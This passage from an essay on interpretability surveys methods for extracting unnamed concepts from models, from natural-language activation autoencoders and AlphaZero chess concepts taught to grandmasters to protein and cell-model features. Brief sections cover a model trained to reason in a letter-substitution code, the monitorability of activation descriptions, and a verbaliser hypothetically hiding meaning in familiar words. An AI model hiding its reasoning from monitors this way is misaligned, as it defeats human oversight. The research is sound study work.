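The known part is a weighted sum of directions for the listed concepts. The unknown part is a weighted sum of about three times as many directions, which the model learns without labels. Training pushes the unknown part to match what is left after subtracting the known part, and penalises overlap between the two. The residual is what neither part captures.

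The final step from activity to words is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. By the team's measure, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions in Steerling-8B, and the residual makes up the rest.

The measure behind this high figure counts a contribution from an unknown concept as a success even if nobody knows what the concept is, so it doesn't show that people understand 87.6% of what the model does. The team tested whether concepts match their meanings only for the known concepts. "Unknown" means only that a concept is missing from the list, so an unknown concept could be something as ordinary as a habit of putting commas before "but".

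Madsen and colleagues also tried having five times as many unknown concepts as known ones, instead of three times as many, and saw no measurable gain. This doesn't establish that the model had run out of unlisted concepts to learn, because they ran the test on a much smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters and a short training run. Their standard design also builds the directions for all the unknown concepts from the same 256 underlying directions, so adding concepts gives the model more combinations of those directions without adding any dimensions.

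Two of their other tests suggest that this limit matters. When they removed the limit, the share of contributions from concepts rose from about 80% to about 90%. When they removed the residual, so that the model had to express everything as known or unknown concepts, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. The residual evidently helped the model in ways that its concepts, named or not, did not replace.

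### Translating activity into text

The newest tools describe activations in English instead of using a dictionary of directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser takes a list of activations and writes a short description of them, and the reconstructor predicts the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstructor's predictions more accurate. The trained pairs scored 60–80% on a scale where 0% means always guessing the average activations and 100% means a perfect copy.

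The descriptions have helped the team find things it was not looking for. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

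Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions but also checked their findings by other means, such as inspecting training data or changing the activations and watching how the model's behaviour changed. They regard the tool as a complement to existing methods.

This approach is unsupervised in that nobody labels the activations, but it uses human vocabulary from the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the reconstruction loss doesn't require a description to be readable, or even to be about the activations. To get readable English, they first train the verbaliser on summaries written by another version of Claude, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

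Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activations, not that it describes them correctly. A phone number likewise identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this objection. The test picked out the true description of some activations in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It did so in only 56–64% of comparisons with fluent versions of the true description that had one, two or four false claims added, where guessing would score 50%.

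Descriptions often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in it, so they read descriptions for general themes and repeated points. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made descriptions better guides to a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. They propose rewarding a description for capturing the whole range of activations it could fit, instead of a single list. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with several changes to the method, but found that long training made some auditing results worse.

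### Can existing words carry a new concept?

A short phrase made of existing words can identify an unlabelled concept. Existing words are also enough when the only difficulty is accessing the concept. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to reason in a simple letter-substitution code, then recovered much of the reasoning from its activations without using the key. Each coded word stood for an ordinary English word, so a correct translation always existed.

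A concept that no short phrase captures is harder to handle. Pierucci and colleagues describe an imaginary feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a program. A verbaliser might write "violated expectation", and the difference between that phrase and the real pattern would fall within the 20–40% that the reconstructor fails to recover. Most of that missing share may be unimportant detail, but the score doesn't show what it contains.

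The verbaliser might also use familiar words as a code. Suppose it wrote "a surprising clause in a contract" whenever the feature was active, including for music. The reconstructor could learn what those words stood for and reproduce the activations perfectly. An analyst who checked the description against a piece of music would find no contract and would reasonably dismiss it as another false claim. A false claim that recurs across otherwise unrelated inputs might therefore be worth investigating.

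A more promising idea is to convey a concept through written examples. The descriptions already contain invented snippets of text, such as lines of verse about a greedy rabbit. A verbaliser could write twenty examples of a concept and twenty near misses, and a reader might learn the concept from these even if no phrase summed it up. Current training does little to encourage this, because it rewards descriptions that help another network reproduce the activations, whether or not they would help a person recognise new examples.

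## The view that people can be taught a model's concepts

People often learn a concept from examples before they have a word for it. Somebody notices a pattern and points out instances to others, and a name follows once enough people need one, as happened with "doomscrolling". If a model's concepts are like this, the lack of a name is only temporary. Premise 3 of the argument against probes, that for some useful concepts nobody can tell examples from non-examples, might then stop being true of a concept once somebody learns it and can label examples for a probe.

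Whether this works for concepts that come from a model is an empirical question. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint, 2025 journal version) reports the most thorough test so far. The researchers searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning with a search procedure that uses those suggestions to explore possible continuations. Each search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if the preferred line follows a plan, some pattern in the network's activations should be consistently stronger along that line than along the rejected ones. They could look for this pattern without knowing what the plan was,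 so they needed no labels.

The researchers first needed positions where AlphaZero might be using an unfamiliar idea. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), covers the same experiment in more detail and explains how they chose these positions. They generated 1,308 games from varied openings and kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves and the difference mattered by the stronger version's evaluation. Both versions already played better than any person.

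For each position they looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the corresponding list for a rejected line. The product v·z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, as a linear probe does. Minimising the total size of the weights drives most of them to zero, so the solution is sparse, meaning it uses only a few activations. The problem is also convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

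Suppose a layer has three activations, and require the preferred line to score higher by at least 1. (Without some margin, weights of zero would satisfy every condition.)

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.5, −0.3, 0.4) |

The smallest solution is v = (2, 0, 0). It scores the preferred line 1 higher at both steps and gives zero weight to the second and third activations, which don't consistently favour the preferred line.

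The real layers had up to 16,384 activations, and Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with rejected lines that branched off at several points. But there were still so many weights and so few moves to compare that some vector would nearly always fit, so finding one is hardly evidence of a concept.

There is better evidence that the method can find real concepts when they exist. Schut tested it on concepts that players already have names for, using vectors fitted to a standard collection of strategic puzzles. The conditions held in 90–92% of cases not used in the fitting. Shifting the network's activations along such a vector also made it better at puzzles on the same theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions rather than merely containing them.

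### The filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the 3,974 searches would have produced vectors that applied to only one position or represented a familiar concept. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that AlphaZero has plenty of familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector they collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the pupil to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the pupil on random positions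 from AlphaZero's games.

Pupils trained on prototypes learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they agreed with AlphaZero about as often as versions that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But they also did better on random positions than the pupils trained on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably good chess in general rather than the particular concept.

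This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Many of them were presumably never concepts, so the figure doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Schut and colleagues also attribute the figure to their rule for choosing the pupil, so a vector may have failed because no version of AlphaZero was unfamiliar enough with it to be the pupil.

The second filter was a novelty score. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own. For each collection they used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find a set of basic directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector v from k of the human directions, and separately from k of AlphaZero's:

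novelty = squared error with human directions − squared error with AlphaZero's directions

For instance, suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and k = 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), its closest approximation to v is (0.6, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), its closest approximation is (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of every 10,000 vectors, 240 would pass the first filter and about 175 both.

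The novelty score is the weaker of the two filters. It compares AlphaZero's games with human games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect AlphaZero's directions to fit them better. Schut and colleagues have some separate evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something extra. In one of the late layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for human games. This difference is suggestive, but an extra direction need not be a concept.

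### Teaching the grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all in the top 0.004% of the world's ranked players. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random. The players received no name or description for any concept, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

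| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

(The thesis gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth player's gain is a single puzzle, and the first player accounts for nearly half of the total. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the puzzles were independent. But they share players and concepts, so the evidence is weaker than that.

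Results by concept are also mixed. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. Any set of whole-number changes with eight rises, three ties, two falls and an average of 0.85 has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it would be if the reported standard error were right.

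A bigger problem is that the study had no control group and, as Schut acknowledges in the thesis, no baseline for a concept the grandmasters had not studied. They may have just learned to look for the kind of move a computer would play, which would have helped with any of the puzzles. Schut replies that players at this level already work with chess programs all the time, so they had little of this left to learn, and that such general learning would be valuable anyway. The first point is reasonable, but the second, though true, doesn't help show that anyone learned a particular concept. A repeat of the study could settle this with fairly little extra work by including puzzles from unstudied concepts in the final stage and checking whether the players improved less on those.

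The scores could also understate what the players learned. Schut noticed that in the final stage the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one.

### What one of the concepts looks like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first sends the bishop two squares further, to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king slightly exposed. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and ends up with the better position. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6.

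A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king, an advance players normally avoid because it exposes the king. The grandmaster called this "not natural". The player solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then solved two of four new ones after studying the first set.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive goals, usually by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. This could be because no short phrase captures the concept, even though people can learn to apply it. It could also be because the vector groups together several unrelated ideas and the player picked up one of them. Two correct answers out of four aren't enough to tell which explanation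 is right.

To better understand the concepts, Schut and colleagues linked them to concepts with names. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word "gezellig", which has no English equivalent, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The researchers linked one concept to another if its presence in a position helped to predict the other. The concept in these two puzzles was linked to gaining space and to recapturing material. However, the full network contains 29% of all possible links, so each link narrows down the meaning only a little.

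The links, and the descriptions in general, suggest that much of the novelty is in how ideas are combined. Provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen are both old tricks, but AlphaZero seems to combine such ideas in situations where they go against human principles. The combination still counts as something only the model had, in the broad sense Schut and colleagues use, but it is closer to a new connection between old concepts than to a wholly new concept.

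The method also selects for concepts that are easy to teach. It can find only concepts that lie along a single direction, and it favours those that use few activations. The first filter then discards any concept that another network fails to learn from examples. An alien concept would be more likely than most to fail at one of these stages, so the grandmasters would probably never have seen it. If the gains are real, they show that people can learn some of the concepts that only a model had, but not what proportion of such concepts people could learn.

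The five concepts on which players did not improve aren't good candidates for alien concepts either, because the players saw only four examples of each and had limited time. Schut points out that a concept another network can learn may still be hard for people.

### Inventing new words

Schut and colleagues avoided language entirely. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should instead extend language with new words for human concepts that machines need to learn and machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. To demonstrate this, they created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

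Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea more fully. They added a new word to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The training used requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. The sample answers all shared a property, such as being a single sentence long, but nothing in the training described that property.

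Next they asked the model what the new word meant. To check each description, they put it into a request in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table below, 0% means the answers were no different from usual, and 100% means they had the property as strongly as the training examples did.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
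|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to help | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well on average, but they fail badly on frequent use of "like", which a person could explain in five words. It is also uncertain whether Gemma was describing what it had learned, because a second, stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for "like", the stronger model may have based its description on how often Gemma used the word, not on the content of its answers.

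One of the synonyms that Gemma gave for its single-sentence word was "lack", which has no obvious connection to short answers. But when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that was not used in the training, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see no connection between them but they have similar effects on models.

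Any strange request may shorten answers somewhat, since the comparison was with requests that had no added instruction. But that can't be the full explanation, because "record", another of Gemma's synonyms, had no effect. "Lack" therefore seems to mean something to these models that it doesn't mean to people. That meaning isn't very alien, since "a request for a terse answer" describes it well enough and a person would soon learn it from a few examples.

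Machine-only synonyms matter more as a warning about how to test explanations. A description can pass the researchers' test because it works on a model, even if it would teach a person nothing or mislead them. Finding out whether a description conveys a concept to people therefore requires testing it on people.

Nearly all of these experiments also taught human concepts to a model, whereas discovery requires teaching a model's concepts to people. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to the original, a property that matches no simple human idea. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the request used the new word, compared with 28% when the request contained five examples instead. The word thus transferred a preference from one model to another, but no person learned what the preference was.

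### Learning by dialogue

The grandmasters all learned from a fixed set of puzzles, while a good tutor would have noticed what each of them was missing. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should act like such a tutor. In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in a long conversation, tracks what the user does and doesn't understand, and uses this to help the user understand the model.

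Schut and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The player could ask questions along the way. This proposal has not yet been tested, and AlphaZero itself has no language. The researchers also suggest a simpler version that doesn't need language, in which a player who disagreed with AlphaZero's plan could try another move and see how the program would respond.

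Kim and colleagues accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss things that a systematic inspection would find. They therefore don't recommend it for checking whether a model is deceptive, except perhaps alongside direct manipulation of the model's internals. These limitations matter less to someone who wants to learn chess or biology from a model with no reason to mislead.

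Evaluation is harder because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one and methods are difficult to compare. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could sometimes stand in for human learners. Given machine-only synonyms, that seems risky as a final test, because a model might learn from a lesson that would baffle a person. Rewarding a tutor when its pupils feel they have understood is also risky, since it could produce something like a human simulator. Asking people to solve new puzzles after the lesson, as Schut and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

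### Explaining moves with reusable motifs

A teacher can also try to put an idea into words and then check whether the words apply to new cases. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses this check to score explanations of chess moves. An explanation counts as good if its ideas, called motifs, still separate good outcomes from bad ones in positions the explainer has not seen.

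They took 100 positions from master games. In each, the best move according to Stockfish, the strongest chess program, kept a modest advantage, and an alternative lost it. Stockfish then played on from both moves to produce three groups of boards:

- *positives*, which follow the best move and keep the advantage
- *negatives*, which follow the alternative
- *nearby negatives*, which start out like the positives but lose the advantage through a later mistake

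A language model saw four positive and four negative boards and had to write a short computer program that returned "true" for the positives and "false" for the negatives. Press and Golubev tested the program on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight new nearby negatives. The program's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups. For example, a program that was right about seven of the positives, six of the negatives and two of the nearby negatives would score 25%.

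The nearby negatives rule out explanations that rely on coincidental features. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might perfectly separate the positives from the negatives in one position, but the pawn will usually still be on d6 after a later mistake, so the motif fails on the nearby negatives.

When Press and Golubev directly asked eight leading language models for motifs, the models did very poorly, averaging about 8%. Press and Golubev then had each model first build a collection of motifs using a method called BinProp. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program checks it against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap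 too much with a better one already in the collection. After 100 proposals, it explains a given move with the three motifs that best combine a large gap with a good fit to that move.

The average across the eight models rose to about 24%. The results for four of them, in chess and in Go, were as follows.

| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
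| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

These are large improvements, but the scores are still low. Tossing a coin for every board would score about 35% on average. A coin isn't a better explanation, because a motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards, so when it fails on a group, it often gets every board wrong and scores zero. Still, the comparison shows how far these motifs are from accounting for a typical move.

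Fifteen chess masters compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance. The study measured which explanations the masters preferred, but didn't test whether they played better after reading them.

There is better evidence that the motifs contain real chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators that each judged positions using only ten motifs. The evaluators built from higher-scoring motifs agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better.

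Most of the motifs are familiar to any club player, such as having more material or dangerous advanced pawns. Some are new but easy to state. One from Opus 5 is true when a much larger share of the opponent's legal moves risk losing the piece that moves. This is a good example of an unlabelled concept, because it has no common name but a phrase is enough to identify it. The method could hardly produce anything stranger, because a language model trained on human writing has to generate each motif as a short program.

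Press and Golubev also say that the score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's own reasoning. BinProp doesn't examine Stockfish's internals, so a motif can be true, useful and new to people without being a concept that the engine has. This hardly matters to a player who wants to improve, but it means that BinProp finds new knowledge about chess that isn't necessarily in the model.

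### Just asking the model

Many capable models can now talk, so asking them whether they know something new may seem simpler than using all these methods. The chess results are a reason for caution, since leading language models mostly gave accidental details of the board when asked for general ideas, although they were explaining another program's moves. The best evidence for asking comes from mathematics, where AI systems now prove famous theorems and write out the proofs in ordinary human notation.

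In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

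This is strong evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system finds. Experts had worked on the problem for years without solving it, yet once they had seen the answer, some of them could apparently present it better. Simplifying a proof normally requires understanding it well, although AI can now help researchers with the simplifying too.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, however. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones in an agreed language, so any new idea in it must be defined using old ones. A protein model can predict a shape, and AlphaZero can choose a move, without producing any reasons. But even a proof doesn't have to show how the system found it. The system may have used a concept that people lack to choose which of countless possible steps to try, and that concept need not appear in the finished proof.

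A computer can also confirm that a proof is correct without anybody understanding it. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

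## Unexpected findings from models of physics and biology

Models of planets, proteins and cells don't write out proofs, so researchers have to look inside them to find out what they have learned. Several teams have done this and reported surprises. For each surprise, it matters whether the team found a new concept or only a new fact about existing concepts, how they recognised it, and whether anything outside the model confirmed it. None of the cases below is a clear example of a new concept taken from a scientific model, though the work on sperm whales comes fairly close.

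### Sun-centred angles

The best-known case in physics is a rediscovery. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network called SciNet. One part compresses observations of a physical system into a few numbers, and another uses only those numbers to answer questions about the system. Researchers can therefore study those numbers instead of the whole network.

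In one test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and was trained to predict their directions in later weeks. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet could store only two numbers, and to move forward a week it could only add a constant to each.

That restriction largely explains the result. In the simulation the planets have circular orbits, so each planet's angle as seen from the Sun grows by the same amount every week. The angles seen from Earth change less regularly. This table shows the planets' positions for 12 weeks after Earth passes between the Sun and Mars.

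| Week | Earth seen from the Sun | Mars seen from the Sun | Sum of these two angles | Mars seen from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 4 | 27.6° | 14.7° | 42.3° | −7.5° |
| 8 | 55.2° | 29.3° | 84.5° | −5.6° |
| 12 | 82.8° | 44.0° | 126.8° | 3.9° |

Seen from Earth, Mars moves backwards and then forwards, so adding a constant cannot predict its position in the sky. This method does work for the Sun-centred angles and for mixtures of them, such as their sum. SciNet stored mixtures of this kind.

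Iten and colleagues recognised the mixtures by plotting the two stored numbers against the true Sun-centred angles, which they knew from their own simulation. Somebody who had never heard of Copernicus would have seen that the two numbers rose steadily and predicted the sky well, but not that they had anything to do with the Sun. Iten and colleagues accept that it remains hard to get human insight from an entirely novel representation. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeats the setup with a method that also learns equations, and again the network stored mixtures of the Sun-centred angles.

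### Counting variables from video

Iten and colleagues point out that the number of stored values can be informative even if nobody knows what the values mean. In simulated quantum experiments, storing more numbers reduced SciNet's errors, up to two numbers for one qubit (the simplest quantum system) and six for two qubits. These counts match existing theory.

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to videos of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each video frame contained 49,152 numbers, but describing a swinging pendulum takes only two variables, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. Chen and colleagues wanted to find the number of variables from the video alone.

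Researchers trained a network to predict the next video frames, then studied how its activations were spread out. If a system has two variables, the activations lie on something like a sheet, and doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours. With four variables, it takes in about 16 times as many. The researchers correctly estimated four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. However, they rounded every estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the method used some knowledge of physics.

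Next, they trained a second network to compress the activations into exactly that many variables. To interpret these variables, they trained another small network to predict known quantities from them, using labels for 30% of the data. For the rigid double pendulum, this network predicted the angle of each arm with an error of about 10 degrees. This method is much like a probe, and it works only for quantities that somebody already knows how to measure.

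For the flame and the lava lamp, there were no such quantities to compare with. Chen and colleagues could say only that the counts looked plausible relative to the other systems, and they left translating the variables into human physics to future work. The number of variables needed to describe a flame is a new fact, but it can be stated using concepts we already have. The variables themselves might be new concepts. They can be used to predict the next frames of the video, but nobody knows what they measure.

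The variables a model finds for a flame may not be the only valid ones. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) stresses that even simple systems have many equally valid sets of variables, which makes it hard to choose a set people can use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes a way to get variables that change more smoothly over time, but human scientists still have to justify and verify the results.

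### Protein features that match no database

Biology has far more candidates. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model typically learns by predicting amino acids hidden from it. Researchers then train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and compare the resulting features with databases of known biology.

*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins, compares the model's features with more than 9,000 known concepts, such as protein families and binding sites, on 100,000 proteins. Most features didn't match any of these concepts. A feature got a label only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size could. In one version of the model, 13.7% of features passed this test, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. For ESM-C, an existing protein model that supplies RumiFold's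 input, the figure was 21.3%. Most of the labelled features detect a known family or domain (a distinct section of a protein).

The other 80% or so are not necessarily unknown biology, because whether a feature counts as explained depends heavily on the test. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) covers a dictionary of 16,384 features for ESM-C, and a team of GPT-5 agents wrote a description for every one. The descriptions fall into 14 categories, such as structural motifs and binding sites, and an agent that has to describe every feature will probably give even a strange one a familiar label.

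Match rates also depend on the model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features from a 3-billion-parameter model captured 233 of 476 known concepts, while features from an 8-million-parameter model captured 72 to 95.

No one seems to have published a count of how many unmatched features researchers have later explained. Simon and Zou (2024) give the clearest individual example in *InterPLM*. They studied a small protein model and found that fewer than 20% of its features matched annotations in Swiss-Prot, an expert-annotated protein database. One unlabeled cluster of features turned out to detect glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Biologists had long known about these enzymes, but the comparison had lacked a label for them.

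Simon and Zou also had a language model describe features based on 40 example proteins and their Swiss-Prot entries. The descriptions predicted fairly well how active the features would be on other proteins, with a median correlation of 0.72. When Simon and Zou shuffled the protein model's parameters, no features matched the database concepts, although hundreds still tracked individual amino acids. So the matches reflect something the model learned. But a description written from database entries will mostly express a feature in terms biologists already use.

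Other teams have found possible new facts. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines models that predict how much heat nanobodies, which are small antibodies, can withstand. Some of the models' features picked out amino acids already known to be stabilising, while others picked out amino acids whose effect on stability nobody had studied. Biologists already have the concept of a stabilising amino acid, and they could test each candidate by replacing it and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

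Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, come closest to looking for new concepts here. They found features that helped to predict a property of proteins but had no known function. They suggest that these features may be involved in unknown mechanisms, and they provide tools for examining them. Choosing features this way is sensible, but their link to unknown mechanisms is still a hypothesis.

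Measurements could also replace some of the database labels. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether features correspond to the local shape of the protein. A researcher could then describe a feature by the shape it responds to, even if no database had an entry for that shape. This widens the search, but someone still has to decide which aspects of shape to measure.

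The best-known example from genome models also involves familiar biology. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) cites earlier work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that found features corresponding to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The screening project also looked for features linked to antimicrobial resistance by comparing feature activity in DNA regions with and without that label, so it could find only features related to a concept the researchers had supplied.

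### A null result from models of cells

A feature can match a database entry without capturing the biology researchers care about. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. At least one entry across five databases matched 52.4% of the 82,525 features in Geneformer and 31.0% of the 24,527 in scGPT.

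Kendiukhov calls 99.8% of the Geneformer features "novel", meaning only that an older mathematical method had not found them. More than half of them match known biology.

Kendiukhov then tested the features against experiments on cells in which laboratories turn down one gene at a time and record which other genes respond. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off. If the models had learned which genes control which, their features should respond in a way specific to each transcription factor's targets. This happened for only 3 of 48 transcription factors, or 5 of 48 when the autoencoder's training data covered several tissues. Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control others.

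A test inside the model had looked much better. Kendiukhov switched off 50 Geneformer features. For the median feature, this disrupted the model's predictions 2.36 times as much for genes matching the feature's database label as for other genes. This is good evidence that the model uses those features, but only the experiments on cells test whether cells work that way. Kendiukhov chose the 50 features because they had many database matches, so the test provides no evidence about unmatched features.

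### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The case that best fits the hopes for microscope AI began with a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The biotechnology company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its researchers then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect the disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

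Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the team expected the classifier to rely on methylation, a type of chemical mark on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated which of its features mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

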